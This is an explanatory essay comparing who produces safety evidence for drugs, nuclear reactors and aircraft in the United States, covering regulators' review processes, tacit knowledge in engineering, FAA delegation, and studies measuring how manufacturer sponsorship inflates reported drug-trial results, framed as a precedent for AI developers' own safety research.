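# Manufacturer-run versus independent safety research in pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and aviation

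## Who produces the safety evidence for drugs, reactors and aircraft?

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a nuclear power plant, and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to deliver an airliner. Each agency requires extensive evidence that the product is safe, and most of that evidence comes from the company seeking approval.

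Safety research is manufacturer-run when the firm whose product is under study designs it, pays for it and carries it out, or hires contractors to do so. In independent research, the manufacturer does not control the funding, design, data or publication. The distinction now matters for AI too, because the companies that build the most capable models also do much of the research into whether those models are safe. Drugs, reactors and aircraft are the obvious precedents for defending or attacking that arrangement.

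### Four activities under one name

People use "safety research" loosely, for at least four kinds of work.

Hazard research is the study of how a whole class of things can go wrong. The *Memorandum of Understanding* between the NRC, the regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the power industry, covers typical subjects such as fire, human error and the ageing of materials in plants that run for decades. Researchers can study these without a particular reactor in mind, and the results are useful to every plant.

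Testing is narrower. It asks whether one product, this drug or that wing, does what its maker intends without doing harm.

In certification, someone with legal authority compares the evidence with a standard and decides whether it is good enough. This does not have to produce new knowledge, and a certificate can be only as good as the standard behind it. Under the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the federal rules on aircraft approval, the FAA must write "special conditions" for any novel feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover. To write them well, the agency needs to know how the feature might fail, which takes research into hazards.

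The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency separate from the FAA, investigates the causes of aviation accidents, but manufacturers supply part of the evidence. A manufacturer must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they happened, including engine failures and the loss of more than one airspeed or altitude instrument in a flight. If an investigation finds that a manufacturing or design defect made a product unsafe, the company must give the FAA the results of its own inquiry on request.

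Many arguments about self-regulation go wrong because they confuse testing a product with certifying it. Drug companies, for example, test their own products but do not certify them.

### Five questions about independence

"Independent" causes similar trouble, because people treat it as a single property that a study has or lacks. It is more useful to put five questions to any piece of safety evidence:

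1. Who pays for the study?
2. Who designs it? The designer picks what to compare, what to measure and when to stop, and those choices can go a long way towards settling the result before anyone collects data.
3. Who holds the data? An outsider who sees only a summary cannot redo the analysis.
4. Who decides on publication?
5. Who judges the result, in the sense of saying whether the evidence is good enough and what should follow from it?

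Safety studies are often independent in some respects but not in others. A university hospital might design and run a trial with a drug company's money while the company keeps the full dataset and can veto the paper. That trial is independent in its design and conduct, but not in who controls the data or publication.

Under their agreement, the NRC and EPRI may share the cost of an experiment, settle its scope and approach together, and jointly check that the data are sound. Each may distribute the final report as it likes, but neither may publish unreleased results without the other's written approval. They may not draw conclusions together, and the NRC must decide by itself what the data mean for its regulations, so that the industry has no part in that judgement even when it has taken part in all the earlier work.

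Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, similarly divide audits of AI models into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. They deal with money separately, by sorting auditors into the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders with no such tie. Their scheme has no separate place for publication, which matters a good deal in medicine, where leaving an unfavourable trial unpublished can mislead every doctor who reads the favourable ones.

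### Drugs

The central evidence for a drug is the randomised trial, an experiment that assigns patients by chance either to the new drug or to a control arm, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might give it mostly to patients who seemed strong enough to bear it, which would make it look better than it is. With enough patients, random assignment should make the two groups similar in everything except the treatment, so a large difference in how they fare probably comes from the drug. But the sponsor, the party that pays for the trial and is legally responsible for it, still picks the comparison treatment, the dose, the length of the trial and the outcome used to judge the drug. Those choices are one source of the sponsorship effect, the amount by which a drug looks better when its own manufacturer funds the trial than when someone else does.

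A new drug goes through laboratory and animal studies, then three phases of trials in people. Phase 3, the last before approval, typically involves several hundred to about 3,000 people, according to the FDA, and often includes a control arm, according to the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research. The sponsor then files a New Drug Application, and the FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review. According to the FDA's public guide *Step 4*, reviewers then have six to ten months. The application must contain reports on all studies, data and analyses, from the animal work onwards. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Inspectors visit the trial sites to look for signs of fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The team makes a recommendation, sometimes after a public meeting of outside advisers, and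 a senior official decides. The FDA can also ask for more studies, and the company then decides whether to run them or give up.

Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the novel drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. The number of studies supporting an approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. The share of studies with industry sponsors rose, while the number supported by the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, fell. On average, results took longer than the one-year legal limit to become public.

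Policy has since changed to match practice. *FDA to allow one pivotal trial instead of two for drug approval* (Beaney, 2026) reported that the agency had decided to accept a single pivotal trial (the main trial on which an approval rests) together with confirmatory evidence, which the law had allowed since 1997. The officials who announced the change, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, deny that it relaxes the standard. Under the July draft guidance, a sponsor with one trial will generally have to show either that the trial is "highly persuasive" or that the confirmatory evidence is strong, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Even so, a sponsor's choices in designing a trial matter more when there is no second trial to contradict it.

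### Reactors

A reactor licence is the NRC's legal permission to build or run a particular plant at a particular site, under conditions that apply for as long as the plant runs. The applicant is usually the power company that will operate the plant, using a reactor vendor's design. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two routes. Nearly all the plants now running were licensed under the older one, which requires a construction permit and later an operating licence. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence that covers both. Either way, the applicant writes a safety analysis report that describes the design and the site, analyses hypothetical accidents and explains which features would prevent them or limit the damage. Much of this evidence is calculation, because nobody can stage a serious accident in a full-size commercial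 plant as a test. NRC staff check the report against the regulations and write their own evaluation. The holder of a combined licence must also complete a list of inspections and tests, and the NRC must verify the results before the plant may operate.

A vendor can separately ask the NRC to certify a standard design, which power companies may then cite in their own applications for 15 years. The NRC relies "primarily on the information submitted by the applicant" for that review, but its research office can check the information with its own experiments and calculations. The agency also puts the application in a public database, except for material it agrees to treat as proprietary.

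Two further checks come from outside the NRC's staff, and both are changing. The first is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that Congress created to advise the agency's commissioners and that has reviewed every application to build or operate a plant. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) carries the agency's November announcement that the committee will concentrate on novel designs and safety-significant issues. The change takes effect 75 days after formal publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. The second check is the public hearing, where opponents can contest an application. These hearings often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a rule under which most should finish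 in about a year and overlap with the staff's technical review instead of starting after it. The rule does not change the standards that applicants must meet.

*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the reactor licensing rules. Another NRC rule lets applicants rely on safety authorisations that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already given to a demonstration reactor, so some of the safety evidence may now come from government programmes.

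### Aircraft

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. An airworthiness certificate clears an individual aircraft to fly because it matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Nearly all the safety evidence goes toward the type certificate. Under the rules in the eCFR, the manufacturer must show that the design meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and sign a statement of compliance. It must conduct all the necessary inspections and tests itself, and normally it may not present an aircraft to the FAA for testing until it has shown that the materials, parts and assembly match the drawings. It then submits the design, test reports and calculations. The FAA may conduct any inspection or flight test it needs, and it issues the certificate if it finds that the aircraft meets the requirements and has no unsafe features.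 The FAA also reviews the manufacturer's proposed methods of showing compliance, and it estimates that certifying a wholly new type takes five to nine years.

Once the FAA has approved a company's design and production system, new aircraft built under them qualify for airworthiness certificates without further proof, although the FAA may still inspect them.

In aviation, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to make official findings on its behalf. The agency sharply distinguishes this delegation from self-certification, saying it "has never allowed companies to police themselves". Drug review has no real equivalent, because a drug company's statisticians may analyse the trial but do not sign the approval for the FDA.

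### The three industries compared

The three agencies check companies' evidence in different ways. The FDA receives the full records of completed trials and sends inspectors to the trial sites. NRC staff mainly study a written analysis, which they can test against their own calculations. The FAA sees the methods in advance and can fly the aircraft, but it leaves part of the checking to the manufacturer's employees.

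Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. They count aviation among those where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, from developing the audit to judging the evidence. For radio-frequency devices, by contrast, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. The account of aviation reflects the FAA's powers accurately, but it can give the wrong impression of who does the work, because the rules require the manufacturer to test first. The comparison does not measure which arrangement catches more faults.

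In the table, the answers describe the usual case for evidence that a company submits for approval.

| | Drug (FDA) | Reactor (NRC) | Aircraft (FAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The sponsor, usually the manufacturer | The applicant and the reactor vendor; government programmes for some demonstration reactors | The manufacturer |
| Who designs the study? | The sponsor; the FDA can ask for more studies | The applicant or vendor, to satisfy NRC regulations | The manufacturer, with methods that the FAA reviews |
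| Who holds the data? | The sponsor, which must give the FDA all studies, data and analyses | The applicant or vendor, which gives the NRC a safety analysis | The manufacturer, which gives the FAA test reports and calculations |
| Who decides on publication? | The sponsor for journal articles; the law sets a one-year limit for posting results | The NRC, which publishes applications except for proprietary material | The manufacturer; test reports go to the FAA and not to a public register |
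| Who judges the result? | FDA reviewers and a senior FDA official, after site inspections and sometimes advice from outside experts | NRC staff and commissioners, with an expert committee, public hearings and the agency's own research | FAA staff, who can run their own tests, and company employees with delegated authority |

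## Why is so much safety research left to the manufacturer?

The usual argument for leaving most safety research to manufacturers is that nobody else could do it as well. The people who designed a product know things about it that outsiders do not, and some of that knowledge never gets into a document that a regulator could read. Firms also own the prototypes and test equipment, can pay for the research, and are legally responsible for the result.

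### Knowledge that engineers cannot write down

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes a definition of the opposite, explicit knowledge, as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and then store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means".

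In a chapter of *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, a historian of engineering and former US government aviation researcher, follows the spread of flush riveting through American aircraft factories between 1930 and 1950. As aircraft got faster, manufacturers wanted rivet heads that sat level with the metal skin, to reduce drag. Firms had to invent tools to cut or press a recess into thin sheet, then test whether the joints held. The angles of rivet heads ranged from 78 to 130 degrees before the industry settled on 100. Berlin's *Flush Riveting Considerations for Quantity Production* (1939), written while firms were still working on the problem, listed strength, appearance, processing methods, production economics and sources of equipment among the things to analyse. Vincenti also found that mechanics developed a feel for how much pressure to apply, which no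 drawing could give them.

He thought it was normal for practice to come before theory. In a 1997 interview ("What Engineers Know", *Invention & Technology*), he said that "you have to look hard" to find a technology where theory came first. If he was right, researchers who know a technology only through its theory will usually be behind the people who make it.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories trying to build a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several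 had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained how this can happen. Someone who works from the circuit diagram naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode is then so long that its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) makes the laser fail. Someone who has seen a working laser builds a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram is correct, but it does not show how long the wire can be.

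The experts did not fully understand the laser either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

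MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, looked for the same thing in the history of the atomic bomb and in its designers' recollections. They also summarised the work in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a significantly different design, although several of their scientists had worked on the American bomb. Designers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two American weapons laboratories, told MacKenzie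 and Spinardi that they still needed human judgement despite having computer programs of up to a million lines. By then the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

Collins's evidence is stronger than the evidence from the bomb, because he could compare laboratories that had personal contact with a working laser with others that attempted the same task without it, although there were only a dozen or so in all. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing know-how explains only part of the four years. And weapons designers have an interest in claiming that no program can replace them. Still, both studies found that good documents were not enough, even for capable scientists who badly wanted to succeed.

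### Design, equipment, liability and cost

Engineers make a product safe mainly through choices about its design, and they need test results while they can still change those choices. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), a study of FAA certification published the next year as the journal article *Trust and technology*, describes the bird-strike test for jet engines. Testers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon, and they have to hit it where it is most vulnerable. In most modern engines that is the leading edge of the fan blade, but in some designs the blade's root or tip may be in more danger. A faster bird does not always make a harder test. The FAA holds that a bird at 200 knots stresses the blades most, while the Air Line Pilots Association doubts the reasoning and points out that aircraft fly faster than that at low altitude. Choosing a fair test therefore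 takes detailed knowledge of the blade. If a separate body tested only the finished design, it would find a weak blade when changing it was most expensive.

The manufacturer also has the prototypes, test rigs and records of failed versions that the research needs. Before approval, a drug company is normally the only source of its drug. To do the same work independently, a government would have to duplicate much of what the firm already has. A former aviation engineer told Downer that this would mean an organisation "parallel to the existing airframers and engine builders", and clearly thought the idea absurd.

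Another reason is that drug sponsors and aircraft manufacturers are already legally responsible for their trials and designs, and it seems reasonable that whoever is responsible for a failure should have the means to look for it beforehand. In 1990, Leroy Keith, a senior FAA official, told a safety conference that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety" and that responsibility rested with manufacturers and airlines.

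Firms also have their own reasons to get safety right. Downer cites a 1980 National Academy of Sciences report, which relied on the manufacturer's interest in avoiding lost sales and lawsuits. His example is the DC-10, an airliner that had a string of well-publicised accidents in the 1970s and 1980s. Downer thinks its bad reputation was statistically questionable, but the airline TWA still took out full-page advertisements saying it owned none. Airlines cancelled their options to buy the aircraft, few bought its successor, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually merged with Boeing.

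The DC-10 is better evidence for the power of reputation than for the power of liability, because, as Downer notes, aircraft manufacturers rarely pay legal damages directly. But buyers punished the company only after people had died. Before a crash, commercial pressure can work against safety, since a manufacturer may stake its whole future on a new design and a failed certification is extremely expensive. Reputation is also likely to have more effect in aviation than in many industries, because the victims of air accidents are, in a phrase Downer quotes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, "neither hidden, random, nor delayed". The victims of a drug can be all three. If a medicine slightly raises the risk of heart attacks among older patients, most of the deaths it causes will look like heart attacks that would have happened anyway. A company's fear for its reputation protects patients much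 less when nobody can see whom the product has harmed.

Another reason is the cost of trials. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guideline on how to write trial protocols, gives a median cost of $21.4 million for industry-funded phase 3 trials and a mean of about £1.3 million for trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research. The gap does not show that companies overspend, because one figure is a median and the other a mean, and public trials often test treatments already in use. But few public funders could take over the industry's trials at industry prices, and it is hard to see why taxpayers should pay to test a product whose profits will go to its maker.

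Limited budgets are one reason regulators leave work to manufacturers. In the rule that established the ODA programme, under which company units do certification work, the FAA (2005) explained that an earlier scheme from the 1950s was meant to let it use manufacturers' knowledge and to make up for its limited resources. It added that the industry's needs had since kept growing faster than the agency's resources. Some objectors replied that the FAA should hire more inspectors. That would help with the staff shortage, which is partly a decision about money, but it would do less to replace manufacturers' knowledge unless the new staff already knew how to design aircraft.

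### Taking part without being in control

Of the five questions about independence, tacit knowledge bears mainly on who designs the study and who judges the result. In a bird-strike test, an engineer who knows the fan blade should help decide where the bird hits it and should be there when the testers interpret the damage. But the engineer's skill does not justify the company keeping the data to itself or vetoing a paper, so tacit knowledge does not settle who should control safety research.

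The case studies barely involve private manufacturers. Los Alamos and Livermore do their weapons work for the US government. Governments and universities ran the laboratories Collins studied, except those of one industrial firm. Aircraft companies did develop flush riveting, but several rivals worked on it with help from NACA and ended up with a common standard. So the small group of practitioners who hold knowledge that outsiders lack need not all work for the firm whose product is under study.

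Knowledge from one project can also become public property. Vincenti's interview includes the story of the Britannia Bridge in Wales, for which railway engineers in the 1840s had to learn how thin iron plates buckle. Engineers later used the results in cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft.

The argument from tacit knowledge is also weaker for drugs than for machines. Making a drug may take a great deal of know-how, but a trial compares what happens to groups of patients, and hospital doctors can do that with a pill they didn't help invent. Under Hróbjartsson and colleagues' checklist, trial teams should describe the treatment in enough detail for others to replicate it, which would be pointless if only the inventor could run the trial. The main argument for leaving drug trials to the manufacturer is therefore cost, which concerns who should pay. A government could collect the money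 from the company and let someone else choose the comparison treatment and the outcomes.

### How the knowledge reaches outsiders

Asking the manufacturer for more paperwork may not be enough for a regulator to understand a design. In *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, Tsoukas criticises management writers for treating tacit knowledge as something that only needs to be made explicit. On his view, a longer report would still leave out what the engineers cannot put into words.

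People can carry the knowledge instead. In four of the twelve main transfers of know-how in Collins's network, someone moved to another laboratory for a long period. Similarly, in a later case from physics, Western laboratories could not match the measurements a Moscow group reported on sapphire crystals, partly because the group supported the crystal in delicate ways, such as on a silk thread greased with pig fat. The Western laboratories succeeded only after physicists from Glasgow visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team visited Glasgow.

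Regulators can do the same by seconding their staff to a manufacturer for a year or two, or by borrowing the manufacturer's engineers. They can place inspectors permanently on site, as the NRC has long done at nuclear power plants, although a resident inspector learns more about how a plant runs than about how its designers chose between alternatives. They can also hire experienced engineers, as the FAA tried to do with a programme of in-house specialists who would advise on difficult certification decisions. According to Downer, the agency identified 23 fields in which it needed such specialists, but by 1998 it had authorised only 11 posts and filled 8.

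None of these methods works perfectly. Britain's bomb project took longer than the American original, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Los Alamos had needed a staff of several thousand, and the few who returned to Britain could hardly have brought back all of its know-how.

Hosts may also withhold information. No laboratory in Collins's study refused a visit outright, and nearly all described themselves as open. But some showed visitors only part of the equipment, and some answered every question but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins blamed competition between laboratories. The most helpful British laboratory was a government one, so far ahead that it had little to fear from the others. A regulator does not compete with a manufacturer,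 but it can delay or block the product, so the firm has its own reason to be guarded. Secondments and inspections are therefore worth much more when the visitor has a legal right to see everything and enough experience to know what to ask for.

### Outsiders who cannot follow the design

One good argument for manufacturer-run research is that a regulator's engineers stop designing when they join the regulator, so their experience goes out of date. Outsiders who have fallen behind will either miss faults or approve whatever the firm shows them. The weapons laboratories had a similar problem with their own staff after the Cold War, when the United States turned from designing new warheads to maintaining the ones it had. According to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that oversees the laboratories, said that all the remaining designers who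 had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit in one bus.

Downer's evidence on the FAA supports the reply. In 1989 an internal review found that the agency had delegated practically all certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, because its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or to check compliance. The branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of test plans, while those responsible for more settled fields, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least. A later review of the training records of 90 certification engineers found that 43 per cent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification.

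The differences between branches suggest that regulators fall furthest behind where the technology is newest, and money alone may not fix that. But the agency, or the people who set its budget, are to blame for the poor training and unfilled posts. Downer believes that even unlimited resources would not close the gap, because FAA staff would still lack intimate experience of the design. He is probably right that the gap would never close completely, but his evidence comes from an agency that had not tried very hard to narrow it.

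Experienced outsiders make mistakes too. The United States funded two rival weapons laboratories so that each could review the other's designs. According to Washington Monthly, Livermore's scientists reviewed the Los Alamos design for the W88 warhead at the end of the Cold War and wrongly concluded that it was unsafe. The rivalry was still useful. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied both laboratories, told the magazine that Los Alamos was the best place to hear about the problems of a big Livermore project.

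### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

Downer mainly argues that the FAA lacks the knowledge to assess every part of an aircraft, so it assesses the people who do. It chooses and supervises the company engineers who act on its behalf, and it learns who in the industry is careful, honest and respected by colleagues. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. In 1998 the National Research Council, an advisory body, recommended a very similar approach. It thought the FAA would improve safety more by examining the competence and integrity of design organisations than by looking for problems in particular designs.

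Regulators in other industries also judge the people doing the work. Downer quotes a regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence who had found that some groups in a single organisation were fit for safety-critical work, while others he would not trust to program a slot machine. An oil-industry regulator asked contractors not to replace key staff without consultation.

This kind of judgement takes some expertise, but less than designing an aircraft. Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can contribute to a field from people who know it well enough to talk seriously with those who can. Downer places FAA staff in the second group. They talk to the manufacturers' engineers throughout a project, so they are likely to hear if respected people have serious doubts. This partly answers the worry about rubber-stamping, but it depends on the doubters speaking up, and the company employs most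 of them.

It also leaves the regulator dependent on the designers' idea of what counts as a safety problem. Campaigners have long called for smoke hoods, sprinklers and backward-facing seats. They argue that about 80 per cent of US airline accidents are survivable and that, by some estimates, fire, smoke and fumes cause about three-quarters of the deaths in them. Airlines resist because the equipment is expensive and might put passengers off. Downer argues that the FAA has struggled to make the case for these measures because it shares the industry's definition of a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. Even a regulator that is excellent at judging which engineers to trust could overlook survivability, because careful, honest engineers might be working only on preventing crashes.

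## How far do manufacturer-funded drug trials favour the manufacturer?

The engineers Downer described might overlook a danger because everyone in their industry thinks about safety the same way. A drug company has a simpler reason to overlook one: an unfavourable trial can make the product fail. Researchers can also measure how much that interest distorts the evidence best in medicine, because companies, governments and universities have often tested the same drugs. Aviation offers no such comparison because no second organisation tests a new airliner from scratch.

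*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. It collected 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded by others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if 60 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

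These ratios measure how often sponsored studies had favourable results, but not how much those studies exaggerated the benefit. Nineteen of the papers reported the size of the benefit, but in ways too different for the reviewers to combine.

The review provides little evidence on whether sponsorship affects findings about harm. Only four papers compared sponsored and independent studies on side effects and other harms. Sponsored studies had favourable results on harms 1.37 times as often, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true figure could be anywhere from about a third less often to nearly three times as often. Sponsorship probably does affect these findings, since a company has as much reason to play down side effects as to play up benefits, but this is an inference. The effect of sponsorship has been measured well only for findings on whether drugs work.

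Some of the difference lies in how authors interpret their data. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) examined 370 trials and found that authors recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice in 16 per cent of trials with non-profit funding and 51 per cent of trials with for-profit funding. The odds of a recommendation were therefore about 5.5 times as high under for-profit funding. After adjusting for how well the drug had worked in each trial, its side effects and the quality of the methods, the ratio was still 5.3. So authors with company money were much more likely to recommend a drug even when its results were no better.

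### Why the usual checks do not find it

Reviewers usually judge whether to trust a trial with a "risk of bias" checklist. They ask whether the investigators assigned patients at random, whether staff could guess which treatment the next patient would get, and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting what (if not, the trial is "blinded"). They also ask whether many patients dropped out and whether the investigators reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and independent studies on most of these points, but sponsored studies had a low risk of bias from blinding 1.25 times as often. A reader who relied on the checklist would conclude that company trials were, if anything, slightly more trustworthy.

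The checklist is a good guide to whether a trial answered its question properly, but it does not cover whether the question was fair. Suppose a company tests its new antidepressant against a dose of an old one that is too low to work well. Even if the company randomises perfectly, blinds everybody and reports every outcome, the new drug will still look better. Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, applied the checklist's current version to hand surgery trials and warned that it may miss this kind of choice.

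Reviewers also fill in the checklist one trial at a time, so it cannot detect unpublished trials. Suppose a company runs four sound trials comparing its drug with an equally effective rival, and by luck its own drug comes out slightly ahead in two. If the company publishes only those two, every trial a doctor can find will be sound and will favour the company's drug. This distortion, which arises when favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones, is called publication bias.

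When the review came out, its senior author, Lisa Bero, said in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". Some of the same people have since worked on the problem. *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes guidance questions that reviewers use to decide whether a trial's funder or its main academic researchers give cause for "notable concern". Reviewers can then repeat their analysis without those trials. In *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, Cochrane encouraged reviewers to use a version that was still unpublished. The tool should help reviewers notice who could have influenced a trial, but it does not measure whether anyone did.

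### The same two drugs under different funders

There is an innocent explanation for much of this. Companies do not choose which drugs to test at random. If they pick the ones they think most promising, and are often right, sponsored trials will have favourable results more often without anyone distorting them.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders. The data come from two large reviews of trials, one covering 21 antidepressants and the other 14 antipsychotics. The main analysis uses 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who get the same treatment). An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, had a tie to one of the authors, or supplied the data from its own website.

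Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next decade and a half funded trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials were double-blind and used the same standard outcomes, although the patients varied, from outpatients in Portugal to inpatients in France.

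Seventeen trials is a small sample. If the funder made no difference and Effexor's 13 wins fell at random among them, the three trials Wyeth did not fund would include at most one win about 12 per cent of the time. The example is suggestive, but the case for a funding effect rests on combining many such comparisons.

Oostrom estimated the effect of sponsorship by comparing the gap in results between a drug and its comparator in sponsored trials with the same gap in unsponsored trials. In 29 sponsored trials of paroxetine (sold as Paxil), 47 per cent of patients on the drug responded, meaning their depression score fell by at least half, against 31 per cent on placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the one unsponsored trial, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a gap of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship is therefore 14 points, though a single unsponsored trial is weak evidence.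 Amitriptyline, an older antidepressant, beat placebo by slightly more in the unsponsored trials, but sponsorship was associated with a better result in 31 of the 42 drug combinations that Oostrom could compare this way.

To combine all the pairs, Oostrom estimates a regression:

yᵢⱼ = α + β·Sponsorᵢⱼ + γ·Xᵢⱼ + G(d,p) + εᵢⱼ

Here y is the efficacy of arm i in trial j, measured relative to the placebo arm, or to the least effective arm if there was no placebo. Sponsor is 1 if the maker backed that arm and 0 if not. X stands for the year of publication and the rating scale the doctors used. G is a separate constant for each drug d within each pair p, so paroxetine against placebo has one constant and paroxetine against Prozac has another. The constant α sets the overall level, and ε covers everything else that makes trials differ. The number of interest, β, is the extra efficacy a drug shows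 when its maker backs the trial.

G is the most important term because it makes the regression compare trials of paroxetine against placebo only with other trials of paroxetine against placebo. If the same company sponsored all the trials of a pair, that pair adds nothing to the estimate of β.

Oostrom finds that β, the increase in a drug's measured advantage associated with sponsorship, is 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. This is about half the average drug's advantage over the weakest arm in its trial, which was 0.35. The standard deviation describes the spread of results across trial arms, so 0.17 does not measure how much better a patient feels. For antidepressants, sponsorship was associated with a response rate 9 to 10 percentage points higher when the comparison was a placebo, and 6 to 7 points higher when it was another drug. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage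 points more likely to be the best in their trial and 10 points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage.

The estimate holds up fairly well when Oostrom varies the method. Sponsored trials tend to come earlier in a drug's life, and a drug approved partly because of lucky early results might look worse in later trials regardless of who funded them. Using only trials published after approval lowers the estimate to 0.145. It falls to 0.10 when larger trials are given more weight, and also when Oostrom excludes trials from before 1991. Both results are statistically significant, but they suggest that small and old trials account for a good part of the headline figure.

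Oostrom finds a larger effect among drug pairs for which every trial had industry money (0.25) than among pairs that include trials without any (0.16). This makes it harder to argue that companies are simply better at running trials, because it is what one would expect if the funder's interest mattered. A government funder comparing Effexor with Prozac has no particular reason to favour either, while trials funded by Wyeth, which made Effexor, and Lilly, which made Prozac, lean in opposite directions, so the gap between them reflects both companies' interests.

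### Where the advantage comes from

A company can get a favourable result for its drug in several ways, and Oostrom's design treats them differently.

One innocent explanation for the gap is that manufacturers may choose better drugs to test. The regression removes this effect because it never compares one drug's trials with another's. According to Oostrom's online appendix, sponsored arms do better than unsponsored arms by 0.38 standard deviations without a control for the drug, and by 0.18 with one. Part of that drop comes from the placebo arms, which count as unsponsored and naturally do worse. But the appendix does confirm that companies fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities do, so the innocent explanation is partly true.

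A company can also make its drug look better by testing it against a weak rival. The regression removes this effect too, because it compares trials of the same pair of drugs. Oostrom measures it separately and finds that a given drug faced rivals that were 0.13 standard deviations less effective when its maker sponsored the trial. This does not seem to have added much to the reported advantage. The estimated sponsorship effect is 0.177 when controlling only for the drug, which leaves in the effect of companies' choice of rival, and 0.171 for identical pairs. The two estimates draw on somewhat different trials, so their similarity may be partly coincidence, but they give no sign that weak rivals were the main source of the advantage in psychiatry. Weak rivals may matter much more in fields where an established treatment is far better than the alternatives.

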